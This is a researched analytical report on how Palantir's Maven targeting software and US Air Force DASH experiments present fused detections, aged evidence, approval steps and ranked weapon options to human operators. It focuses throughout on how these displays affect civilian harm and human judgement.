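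The software can make a similar mistake with moving objects. If two white trucks drive under a bridge and leave in different directions, it may assign one truck's track to the other. It also makes the opposite error when it fails to match two reports of the same launcher and shows two launchers.

To catch a wrong match, an operator would need to see each report's original position and error, and why a person or the software joined the reports. A fused symbol with an error of 19.6 metres does not show the 130-metre gap. The operator would also need a way to separate the reports again.

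Palantir's *Observation linking basics* describes how a user who suspects that two tracks come from the same plane can link them without merging them. Both tracks remain in the system, and the user can remove the link later. If track A is linked to B, and B to C, the software does not treat A and C as related, which prevents a chain of weak matches from becoming one confident identification.

Palantir contrasts linking with "object resolution", which replaces the separate items with a merged one. An operator who opens a resolved object is therefore further from the original reports than one who opens linked items. Neither description includes a measure of how likely a match is to be right, so an operator might not be able to tell a near-certain link from a guess. The ability to undo a link helps only someone who already suspects the link is wrong.

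### Old information shown as current

A target record's last update can be more recent than some of the evidence in it. If an analyst attaches a photograph today, the record's last update is today, even if the only evidence about who uses the building is two years old. A new satellite image may make the update date more misleading, because the image confirms that the building still stands at those coordinates but shows little about who is inside.

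Evidence of what a building is used for becomes less reliable with time, and analysts can at least estimate how fast. Suppose staff were 90% sure that a building was a command post, and command posts of this kind have a 10% chance of moving out each week. If nobody checks again, the probability after four weeks is 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 59%. A record that still shows the label "command post", or a score of 90%, gives the estimate from four weeks earlier. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence likely led to a strike on an Iranian school, according to an NPR text that Stealth Edit Watch preserved, though nobody has confirmed that AI played a role.

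An operator needs to see the age of each piece of evidence, especially the date of the original observation. Published products handle age better than the other two things an operator would want to know, origin and dissent. *Create Target Intel Target* requires a "valid time" for every piece of intelligence but allows the source to be left blank. Palantir's product sheet *Target Workbench* (2023) also advertises warnings about the "decay time" of intelligence and a view of how recent it is.

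Such a warning is useful only if somebody has set a sensible decay time. Ten minutes may be right for a mobile launcher and ten years for a bridge, but there is no obvious decay time for a building that could change from a barracks to a school. The recorded time may also be the wrong one. *Intelligence*, the general model for reports, requires the time at which somebody reported the information and lists no separate field for the time of observation, so the informant's three-day-old sighting would look as recent as his report.

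A report can have a correct date and still give the wrong location. Manson describes an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001 in which the device that supplied the coordinates ran out of battery. When it came back on, the coordinates had reset to the device's own position, and the missile struck the American operators. The coordinates were only moments old, so no check of their age would have caught the error. Somebody would have had to notice that they gave the device's position instead of the enemy's.

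### Disagreement hidden in a single label

Suppose a building has a 10% chance of being a command post before any reports arrive. Two independent reports then say it is one, each nine times as likely if that is true as if it is false, and nothing contradicts them. The probability rises to 90%. Now suppose there are three such reports, and a fourth, from an analyst who knows the town, identifies the building as a council office with an armed guard. If her report is nine times as likely when the building is not a command post, it cancels one of the other three, and the probability is again 90%.

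The operator should act differently in the two cases. In the second, the operator has a specific alternative to test, perhaps by watching who arrives in the morning. A label that reads "command post, 90%" removes that opportunity, even though the arithmetic is correct.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, describes a fictional man called Christo, whom the software rates seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as a member of the enemy army. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections are members, so most of his online contacts are not. He has also called members six times in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near one of their bases three times. A brother in the army who lives near the base could explain the calls, the visits and some of the online connections, so the score may count one fact several times. The analyst can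 open the evidence but has three minutes to do so. Airwars invented the example to make a point, and real systems may weigh evidence better, but any single score would discard the same information.

Product documents offer the least detail on how to handle conflicting evidence. *Create Target Intel Target* has no field for evidence against a target. In *Intelligence*, a report can serve as "supporting evidence" for a damage assessment, but the data model lists no relation for evidence against one. Palantir also requires users to convert different confidence systems to a single scale from 1 to 5. A staff that rates a source's reliability separately from a claim's likelihood would have to combine both ratings into one number. A 3 could mean that everyone is moderately sure or that two analysts disagree completely.

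An analyst can still record dissent by attaching a contrary report or writing her objection in the description. *Target Workbench* also keeps a list of changes to each target, which could show that somebody replaced one label with another. If the software flagged every conflict, operators would learn to ignore the flags, because sources constantly disagree about trivial things such as a 20-metre difference in position. A reasonable rule would be to flag a disagreement whenever the minority view, if correct, would make the strike unlawful or pointless, as in the case of the council office.

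People have told Manson that systems like Maven could improve accountability because every piece of data is tagged and investigators can trace it. That may prove true of post-strike inquiries, which can take months. But an approving officer would have to find the analyst's objection before the strike, by opening the attachments one at a time.

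## What the operator sees: the map, the target board and the approval steps

Staff who work on a target in MSS use two main screens, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that draws on public demonstrations and training material. One is a map marked with detections. The other is a board, laid out like project-management software, where each target is a card that moves through columns. Most of what outsiders know about these screens comes from a March 2026 Pentagon demonstration and a 2023 Palantir product sheet.

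### From the map to the board in three clicks

Manson told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that Cukor wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot to take an object's coordinates and target it. The same dot shows where the object is and, when clicked, starts the process of attacking it. Cukor's idea was controversial within the Maven team.

Stanley showed the current version at a Palantir conference. His screen combined satellite imagery with several data feeds, including flight tracking. He narrowed a list of potential targets to a single car in a parking lot, according to a Business Insider report that Awesome Capital reposted as *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). Three clicks ("left click, right click, left click") moved a detection into the targeting workflow.

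Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* combines a transcript of the talk with the site's own notes on what the screen showed. In those notes, the detection became a card on a board with four columns: Deliberate, Dynamic, In Execution and Complete. The software then recommended an asset for the strike, a machine gun on a Stryker armoured vehicle that could engage the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The demonstration ended with a damage assessment that put destruction above 95% and collateral damage at zero. Stanley said the whole sequence had taken hours when the project began.

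The three clicks Stanley showed only put a detection on the target board. Choosing an asset and ordering the strike came later. *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, by Bivens, overstates this in its subtitle, which claims that a few clicks finalise the selection of a target.

Making it easy to add cards to the board can increase reviewers' workload. If adding a card takes five seconds and reviewing it properly takes ten minutes, an analyst who adds cards for one minute creates two hours of work for a reviewer. When staff transferred detections between systems by hand, the tedium probably limited how many they passed on.

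It is also unclear when anybody checks the label. CSIS writes that analysts remain responsible for validating AI-generated labels and that MSS makes this quick, but Stanley described going from detection to the target board without mentioning a separate validation step. An analyst may have to confirm the label first, or the three clicks may count as confirmation. An approving officer would want to know which, because in the second case nobody may have looked hard at the image. Commanders may not see an unmarked image either. Defense One reported that Stanley said in September that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

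Stanley never rejects a target, sends one back or waits for approval in the transcript. This is weak evidence about real use, since he spoke for ten minutes and wanted to show speed. His account of how the Pentagon designs such workflows is more informative. He said that during the Scarlet Dragon exercises his team found an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, and concluded that the problem was the workflow, not the AI. He now asks nine questions before introducing AI into a decision, including how far it will reduce human input. None of them is about how a user would refuse a proposal, although the answer to "How are you measuring success?" could include a count of mistakes.

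### One card on the board

Palantir's 2023 product sheet describes a board called Target Workbench, and Palantir lists target management among the baseline capabilities of MSS. The sheet and the company's developer documentation are both a vendor's descriptions of a configurable product, and neither shows how any unit has set it up.

The card for the building that may be a command post has a profile tab for general information and an intelligence section where users attach detections, photographs and documents. It also has a location, which a user can enter or link to the live position of an object.

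A fixed location is enough for a building, and the live link keeps a truck's card current. But the truck may drive from an empty road into a market after an officer has approved the strike, and the officer's judgement about civilian harm would then apply to the wrong place. Palantir doesn't explain whether an approval still stands if the target moves.

The board also draws on the high-payoff target list, on which a commander ranks the kinds of target whose loss would most help the operation. Palantir writes that this list defines what users can add to the board. If the list includes command posts but not fuel trucks, an analyst may have to ask for an exception to add a fuel truck. This narrows the analyst's choice with good reason, since the commander has decided what the force should focus on.

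Users can sort and group the cards, and the order affects how much attention each target gets. Suppose an officer has 40 cards to review in a shift. If the most valuable targets come first, the officer might review a well-known air base while fresh and a doubtful building near the end of the shift, when tired. If the targets with the oldest evidence come first, the doubtful building might be at the top. The officer can open the same files in both cases, but sorting by value encourages the officer to ask how soon a unit can strike, while sorting by the age of the evidence encourages the officer to ask whether the target is still there.

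Palantir also advertises warnings, including some about ageing intelligence. The operator can read a warning and still proceed. Palantir does not describe a lock that would hold a card until somebody had refreshed the evidence. Whether a lock would be better is debatable, because it would reduce the operator's discretion, and an officer may have good reason to act on an old photograph of a bridge.

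The no-strike list can appear alongside the target. This is an improvement on keeping the list in a separate system, because a hurried officer no longer has to remember to look there. But Palantir overstates the benefit when it says the integration helps give users "a complete picture of a potential target's environment", since the list contains only registered sites. A clinic that opened last month in a rented house won't be on it, and will look like any other house on the map.

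### Approvals as stops

An "Approvals" setting in Target Workbench determines which approvals a target needs before anyone can act on it. Of the features in the product sheet, this one does the most to protect discretion, because it lets a particular person stop the process. In a headquarters that clears targets by telephone, a rushed officer can forget to call the legal adviser. If the board requires the adviser's approval, the target's card should stay where it is until she gives it.

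Palantir describes these approvals as applying to "sensitive targets or in sensitive contexts". Somebody must therefore recognise that a target is sensitive, probably from its record. If the record wrongly identifies a clinic as a command post, and nobody has registered the clinic as a protected site, the extra approval may never apply. The rule works well only when the sensitive site is already known, as with a military radar next to a known hospital.

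Extra approvals also add little when each reviewer relies on the previous one. *Kill Chain* retells a case from the 1999 Kosovo air war, in which Jon Lindsay served as a US Navy intelligence officer and which he later studied. The CIA had nominated a Yugoslav government procurement office as a target. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists.

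The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database of facilities still listed its old location. Reviewers missed the error because each validation relied on an earlier one. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst called headquarters with doubts. When staff there asked him about collateral damage, he couldn't name a specific concern, and the strike went ahead.

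A modern target board could reproduce both failures, though none was involved here. Four approvals that rest on the same wrong coordinates provide little more assurance than one, as with copied intelligence reports. A doubt can also get lost if the approval form covers a different question, as happened to the analyst on the telephone.

The person who approves a strike matters as much as the approval step. The same essay recounts Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British and American officers led different shifts. The British officers reconsidered risks more methodically before approving strikes, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The essay attributes this record to their caution, which is plausible, but they also worked under stricter rules of engagement, and the essay gives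 no matching figures for the American shifts.

The number of people who must approve a strike can vary within one system. *Kill Chain* reports that after an officer picks a weapon in MSS, the software either sends the target to another officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on who is using the software. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. A phone can display a photograph and a map, but comparing several conflicting reports on one is difficult.

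In another example a Palantir representative gave Rozouvan, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal limits.

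Official assurances about human control allow for all of these arrangements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Another Palantir executive told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision, and added "That's the current setup", which Bivens does not find comforting. Both statements would be true of a strike that passed an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and also of one that a single person approved by pressing a button on a tablet.

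### Who sees which part of the case

Palantir restricts what each user sees by role and security classification. In the company's example, a user with "imagery analyst" permissions sees only the columns relevant to that job, such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval".

Armed forces have good reasons to limit what each person can see, and they did so long before they had software like MSS. An informant may die if too many people can read his report, and an imagery analyst doesn't need the flight plan of the aircraft that will carry out the strike.

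But the restriction can also keep people from seeing information that would change their judgement. Suppose an imagery analyst sends the suspected command post for approval on Monday. On Wednesday she notices children's bicycles outside it in a new photograph. If she cannot see that the card has reached execution, she may add the photograph to the file without realising that someone should phone the commander at once. Palantir writes that a target's current status appears beside its security marking, which might alert her, but doesn't explain whether users without access to a column can still see that status.

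The approving officer can see that a target is ready, but he may lack clearance for an intercepted radio call that persuaded everyone else. He then has to trust a summary or refuse a target that his colleagues consider sound. A senior officer has access to everything in some headquarters, but there may be others where no single person has read the whole case.

Restricted columns can also prevent people from learning from their mistakes. An analyst who never sees the damage assessment doesn't find out that the "command post" was a council office, and may make the same mistake again. Palantir describes the shared picture as both common and access-controlled, so how much of it an analyst sees depends on her permissions.

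### Rejecting, deferring and asking for more evidence

On a board of this kind, users bring targets "from the identification to execution and evaluation", as Palantir puts it, so moving a card to the right counts as progress. An officer may decide to watch a building for another week, and that may be the best choice available, but the board shows only that the card hasn't moved.

Whether the officer can refuse as easily as he can proceed therefore depends in practice on the screen. Public documents contain only part of the answer.

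| What the operator wants to do | What public documents show |
|---|---|
| Add a detection to the board | Three clicks in Stanley's demonstration |
| Advance a target | Move it to the next column, with approvals where the unit requires them |
| Reject a target | No specific step in the product sheet or the demonstration |
| Defer a target | No specific step in either |
| Ask for more evidence | Users can order satellite images, but Palantir's example places this before nomination and after the strike |

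Officers may still be able to reject a target even if a product sheet shows no "reject" column. Units can rename and add columns, so they could create one called "Rejected" or "On hold". Palantir says that users can change the process when their first assumptions turn out to be wrong. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* quotes a 2024 report by CSET's Emelia Probasco on military leaders' goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour. Those decisions include "choosing and dismissing targets", so the leaders clearly expected some rejections.

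If a target's card disappears after someone refuses it, another analyst may nominate the same building the next day without knowing that anyone objected. Returning the card to the investigation column with a written reason would let the next analyst answer the objection. Requiring a reason only for refusals would make refusing harder than approving, so the software could require a short reason for either decision, at least where evidence is old or sources disagree.

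An officer who clicks a button marked "request imagery" may receive nothing before a mobile launcher drives away, because a new image requires a satellite in the right place or an available drone. For a building that will still be there tomorrow, the delay may matter little, and the button would be worth having next to the one for approval.

Staff were under pressure to move targets forward before digital target boards existed. Lindsay studied special operations in Iraq and found that once a target was on a PowerPoint slide, it became harder for staff to question as its folder grew. They had more ways to add to a case than to check its quality. Under the US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, however, targeteers were to move "back" to refine objectives as well as "forward". A digital board could make moving back easier than a slide does, since a reviewer can open the original evidence from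 the target's card. The board would also need a simple way to move a target back, which the published material doesn't describe.

### A shared record and scattered responsibility

Supporters have a reasonable case for keeping target data in one shared record. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET's judgement that the manual process is full of inefficiencies and opportunities for error, from collecting data to seeking and granting permission. If staff copied each target's coordinates through eight systems by hand, with a 1 in 200 chance of a mistake at each of the seven transfers, copying alone would introduce errors in about 3% of targets. A shared record removes those transfers, and everyone with access sees the same version.

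The list of changes that Target Workbench keeps for each target also serves as an activity log, covering moves between columns and edits to the damage assessment. Palantir says the log is meant to make decision-making transparent. It is more reliable than memory for establishing who approved what. As Palantir describes it, though, the log records changes to the card but not what the officer looked at beforehand. An entry might show that a major moved a target to execution at 02:14, but not whether he had opened the photographs. Some systems could record that too, and a headquarters could use the data to test how carefully people review targets.

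Critics worry about what happens to responsibility when the work consists of many small steps. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls the result distributed agency. She argues that people and software working together share agency, the ability to make choices and act on them, so nobody can understand the decision by looking at the human or the machine alone. She places these arrangements on a spectrum, with more room for human judgement at one end and more for the machine's output at the other.

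The suspected command post is an example of what she means. An engineer chose the display threshold, and software matched the radio to the building. An administrator laid out the columns, a staff officer wrote the priority list, an analyst clicked three times, and a commander approved. Each of these people can honestly say they made only a small part of the decision. The analyst only proposed the building for others to check, and the commander trusted a file that several specialists had already handled.

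Responsibility was also spread widely in the huge targeting cell of 2003, and a 20-person cell might make it easier to find out who did what. Bode would reply that adding software changes the relationship, because its output comes without the context a person could supply. A commander given a score can't ask it why a building was judged a headquarters or hear hesitation in the answer, as he could with a colleague. Her paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how far any system has shifted decisions towards the machine. It is still useful for setting priorities, because she considers machine influence less worrying in data processing than in target nomination. The three clicks in Stanley's demonstration move a detection from data processing towards target nomination.

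Artificial Bureaucracy makes the criticism more sharply, arguing that a bureaucracy in software "does not bend". Meetings and briefings were slow, the essay says, but they gave people a chance to notice when a case didn't fit the categories. Now the rules of engagement are columns on a board.

Stanley said only that each column produces a different type of decision-making process, which doesn't establish the essay's claim that the software contains the rules of engagement. Units can also change the Maven Smart System a good deal. The Kentucky National Guard reports that five members of its 138th Field Artillery Brigade worked beside a Maven representative at an air base in Qatar and could recommend changes to suit artillery. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a course that teaches instructors to build their own applications and AI agents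 for their units or commanders.

But people make those changes in advance, and they need the permissions and skills to do so. An officer who meets an unusual case has to work with the columns already on the screen, and may not know who chose them or why. According to Awesome Capital, an Army guide to data literacy says staff need only "a cursory understanding" of how systems like MSS work.

If the strike goes wrong, the officer is the easiest person to blame. Bode borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a process they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The activity log could make this worse, because it would record the officer who moved the card, but a list of changes to one target wouldn't necessarily include the administrator who designed the columns or the engineer who set the threshold months earlier.

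## How the software ranks weapons and courses of action

Once a target is on the board, the staff has to choose a weapon that can reach it in time and destroy it, on an aircraft or gun that nobody needs more urgently elsewhere. Software now does much of this matching, known as weapon-target pairing. CSIS reports that MSS includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks assets for a given strike. That algorithm is not public, but the mathematics behind such tools is well known, and the US Air Force has described a series of experiments with similar tools.

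### Filtering, scoring and ranking

Suppose a staff wants to strike the suspected command post on the edge of town and has five assets: a jet, an attack helicopter, an armed drone, a howitzer and a surveillance drone. A pairing tool typically begins by removing the assets that cannot do the task, in this case the howitzer, which is out of range, and the surveillance drone, which has no weapon. It then scores and ranks the other three. According to CSIS, a user in the Pentagon's demonstrations of MSS can compare options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

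The operator sees three ranked options but may not see the two assets that the filter removed. If the howitzer moved closer this morning and nobody updated its position, the filter has removed a usable gun. Removing the surveillance drone may matter more. The filter tests only whether an asset can strike, so it excludes a drone that can't destroy the building but could watch it for another hour.

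Comparing two tools would expose some of these problems. If one put the jet first and another the drone, the operator would see that the order depends on assumptions. Palantir advertises that its Target Workbench can connect to several "Effector Pairing solutions", but doesn't explain whether users can see two rankings side by side. (An effector is anything that produces an effect on a target, from a bomb to a radio jammer.) Palantir also advertises that the Workbench records users' decisions so that staff can evaluate them later.

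### The textbook assignment problem

One person can rank three assets against one target by hand. But if each of 10 different missiles can go to one of 20 targets or stay unused, there are about 17 trillion possible plans. According to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), this problem typically needs a solution within a few seconds, so a person can't work through the plans by hand.

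In the textbook version, the software looks for the plan that leaves the least target value standing:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The symbols have these meanings:

- j stands for a target and i for a type of weapon.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number that the staff assigns.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type i that the plan sends against target j. The software chooses these whole numbers and cannot use more weapons of any type than the force has.
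- Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapon types" and Σⱼ means "add up over all targets".

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives one weapon. Raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that the target survives all the weapons of that type, and the product across types gives the chance that it survives all the weapons assigned to it. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the target's expected surviving value. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) instead maximises expected damage, which gives the same answer because destroyed and surviving value always add up to the same total.

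Suppose two missiles each have a 70% chance of destroying their target, and the software assigns them to minimize the expected value of the targets that survive. If a command post is worth 10 and a launcher is worth 6, firing one missile at each leaves 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. Firing both at the command post leaves 10 × 0.3² + 6 = 6.9, and firing both at the launcher leaves 10.54, so the software assigns one to each. If a staff officer then raises the value of the command post to 30, splitting the missiles leaves 10.8 and firing both at the command post leaves 8.7. The software now assigns both missiles to the command post and none to the launcher, even though the launcher's value has not changed.

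In the original example, firing nothing leaves 16, the worst result. Under this formula, any missile with some chance of destroying something improves the total, so the software leaves a target alone only when it runs out of useful weapons. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adds a cost for each weapon. If a missile costs 5 in the same units, the software doesn't fire one at the launcher, because doing so would gain only 4.2. The missile is held back to save it for other uses, not because of doubt that the object is a launcher.

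This formula handles doubt about the target badly. If the staff were only 20% sure that the building was a command post, an engineer could cut its value from 10 to 2. Assigning a spare missile to it would still improve the total, because the formula does not count the loss if the building turns out to be a council office.

The formula also assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently, which can make a plan look more likely to succeed than it is. Under this assumption, two missiles that each have a 70% chance of destroying the target have a 91% chance together. But if the usual reason for failure is wrong coordinates, the second missile will land in the same wrong place as the first, and the true figure stays close to 70%.

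### One weight changes the top option

Practical tools often use simpler scores instead of solving the full problem. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on guided interceptors, explains that solving the assignment and the flight paths together takes too long at realistic scale. Engineers therefore score each pairing on a few measures and give each measure a weight that determines how much it counts.

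This invented example shows how those weights affect the three remaining assets. Each option starts with ten points on every measure. It loses one point for every 2 minutes, every 10 km and every 50 kg of fuel (rounded), and two points for each civilian death the staff expects. The resulting scores are in brackets.

| Option | Time to strike | Distance | Fuel | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
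| Jet | 4 min (8) | 60 km (4) | 300 kg (4) | 4 (2) |
| Helicopter | 10 min (5) | 40 km (6) | 100 kg (8) | 2 (6) |
| Drone | 18 min (1) | 30 km (7) | 5 kg (10) | 1 (8) |

The tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The next table shows the totals under three settings.

| Weights | Jet | Helicopter | Drone | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 3, distance 1, fuel 1 | 32 | 29 | 20 | Jet |
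| Time 1, distance 1, fuel 1 | 16 | 19 | 18 | Helicopter |
| Time 1, distance 1, fuel 1, civilian harm 1 | 18 | 25 | 26 | Drone |

The aircraft and the building are the same in every row, and only the measures and their weights change. The jet ranks first if time counts three times as much as the other measures, and last if all three count equally. The drone ranks first once civilian harm is added as a measure. A high weight on time makes sense against a launcher that is about to drive away, but much less against a building that will still be there tomorrow. An operator who sees only the ranking would not know which weights were used, or that the helicopter led by a single point in the second row.

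The allocation paper on critical infrastructure suggests a different display. It treats damage and weapon cost as separate aims and looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. All three options in the example are on the frontier, since the jet is fastest, the drone is best on everything else and the helicopter falls between them. If the screen showed the frontier, the operator would decide how to trade minutes against lives, instead of the software applying a weight set in advance.

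### Civilian harm as a limit, a cost or a missing column

Engineers can build civilian harm into a ranking in two ways, or leave it out. One way is a hard limit, which removes every option whose expected harm exceeds a set figure. If the limit in the example is three expected civilian deaths, the software removes the jet, however fast it is, and the helicopter ranks first under the first row's weights. A limit is easy to explain and audit, but the ranking ignores any harm below it. The helicopter beats the drone by 29 to 20, although the staff expects the helicopter to kill twice as many civilians.

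If the software treats civilian harm as a penalty in the score, any amount of harm counts, but other factors can outweigh it. If civilian harm has a weight of 1 and somebody raises the weight on time to 4, the jet scores 42, the helicopter 40 and the drone 29. A minute and an expected death are then worth two points each, so the tool treats them as equal. Few commanders would approve that exchange rate in writing, but an administrator could set it without noticing by moving a slider marked "time".

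If the software leaves out civilian harm, the operator sees the first table's ranking without its last column. The jet's 32 points look like a clear recommendation, and the operator has to remember to look elsewhere for the four deaths. In the technical literature, weapon cost seems to be a more common second aim than limiting civilian harm. *Distributed Marginal Return* balances surviving target value against the cost of the weapons, and the GPU paper balances surviving targets against the number of weapons used. Neither includes civilian harm in its aims. This is understandable for papers about algorithms, some of which concern defence against incoming missiles, but a developer who copied the standard objective for strikes near a town would also leave out civilian harm.

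The safest design probably combines a limit on expected harm with a column that shows the operator each option's expected harm. The limit would exclude the worst options, and the column would let the operator compare the rest. Neither would replace the legal judgement, which weighs the expected harm against the military advantage of the particular attack.

Both would also depend on the target record. If nobody has entered the families on the upper floor, every option may show zero expected deaths and pass a hard limit. The screen should distinguish between a zero recorded after a check found nobody and a zero shown because nobody checked. An average can also mislead, since one expected death may mean a near-certain single death or a 5% chance of killing 20 people.

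### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best public evidence on how well such tools work comes from a series of US Air Force trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies get about two weeks to build a tool that helps air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, with one part of their job. The battle managers then try the tool in simulations in Las Vegas.

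In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews ran a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that planning was seven times faster, with no more mistakes than humans made. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the crews had already worked through a similar scenario.

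#### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025, DASH 2 tested weapon-target pairing. Six companies and one military team wrote software to find the best available weapon for destroying an identified target. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When an order arrived, the software produced a ranked list of effectors, often with reasons for the ranking, and the battle manager chose from it.

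Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. By Claude's figures, the software was about 120 times faster overall, or 400 times faster per option, but produced only about three times as many options. The two officers may have been describing different tools or counting differently.

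According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. At that rate, an operator would have three minutes per problem to read about 300 solutions, or 0.6 seconds for each. In practice a person can read only the first few, so the ranking determines which alternatives the operator can consider.

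The Department of War described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. For one vendor, it projected that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

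These statements are compatible. If people and software both get 70% of their options right, about one of a human team's three options is bad, as are three of the software's ten. The software also offers seven good options instead of two, but somebody has to tell them from the bad ones. As Breaking Defense pointed out, subtle errors like the infrared weapon are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

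The software had not accounted for weather, which DefenseScoop lists among the many things battle managers weigh when they choose a weapon. Risk to civilians is also on the list, but the published results don't show whether the tools took it into account. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the missing checks and said a real system would take longer to build.

The software also benefited the operators' discretion, because a machine-made list can contain real alternatives that they would never have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The scenario included Navy ships, Army missile batteries and space systems that Air Force staff rarely use.

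#### DASH 3: writing whole plans

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from single weapons to whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance to support it. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs, gives the official results. The software produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

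This is an impressive result for the best tool, but it compares the winner of a competition with typical human performance. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives a figure for the other tools. Ohlund himself listed several further caveats for Breaking Defense:

- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience of electronic warfare.
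- The organisers put the crews under stress and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure.
- The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data that they normally use.
- The company with the 97% score had first cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use.

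The setting was fair in some respects, because staffs in a war also face unfamiliar problems under stress and rarely get clean data from an enemy. But a human team given the material in a better form might have scored above 48%. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, the factor behind Claude's infrared example from DASH 2, so human organisers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield.

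The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. The public accounts don't define "viable and tactically valid" or explain whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. A plan could meet that description and still be a poor decision if, for example, it gave a valid route to the wrong building. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, a more modest assessment than the 97% figure. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

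#### The 2026 experiments: linking the tools

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the capabilities for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

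Errors compound when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the crews saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. A shared interface makes the system easier to use, but an operator may not notice when a weaker tool has replaced a better one.

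The Air Force held another two-week DASH in July 2026, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. This time the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, a useful test of whether software adapts in time when a permitted option becomes forbidden. The article mentions software that measured the crews' performance in real time, but doesn't give the share of workable plans or describe how the tools handled the new rules.

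### Whether waiting is on the menu

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to consider every possible effect so that staff can present commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions". None of the public accounts of MSS or DASH describes "do not strike", "wait" or "observe longer" as an option. In Stanley's demonstration of MSS, the software recommended a machine gun on an armoured vehicle as the way to strike. The task in DASH 2 was to find the best weapon to destroy a target that somebody had already identified.

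A pairing tool can reasonably score only ways to attack if the staff decided to strike at an earlier stage and a separate person approved the target on good evidence. This design is harder to defend if one officer approves the target and the weapon on the same screen, because that officer sees several scored ways to attack and no scored alternative to attacking.

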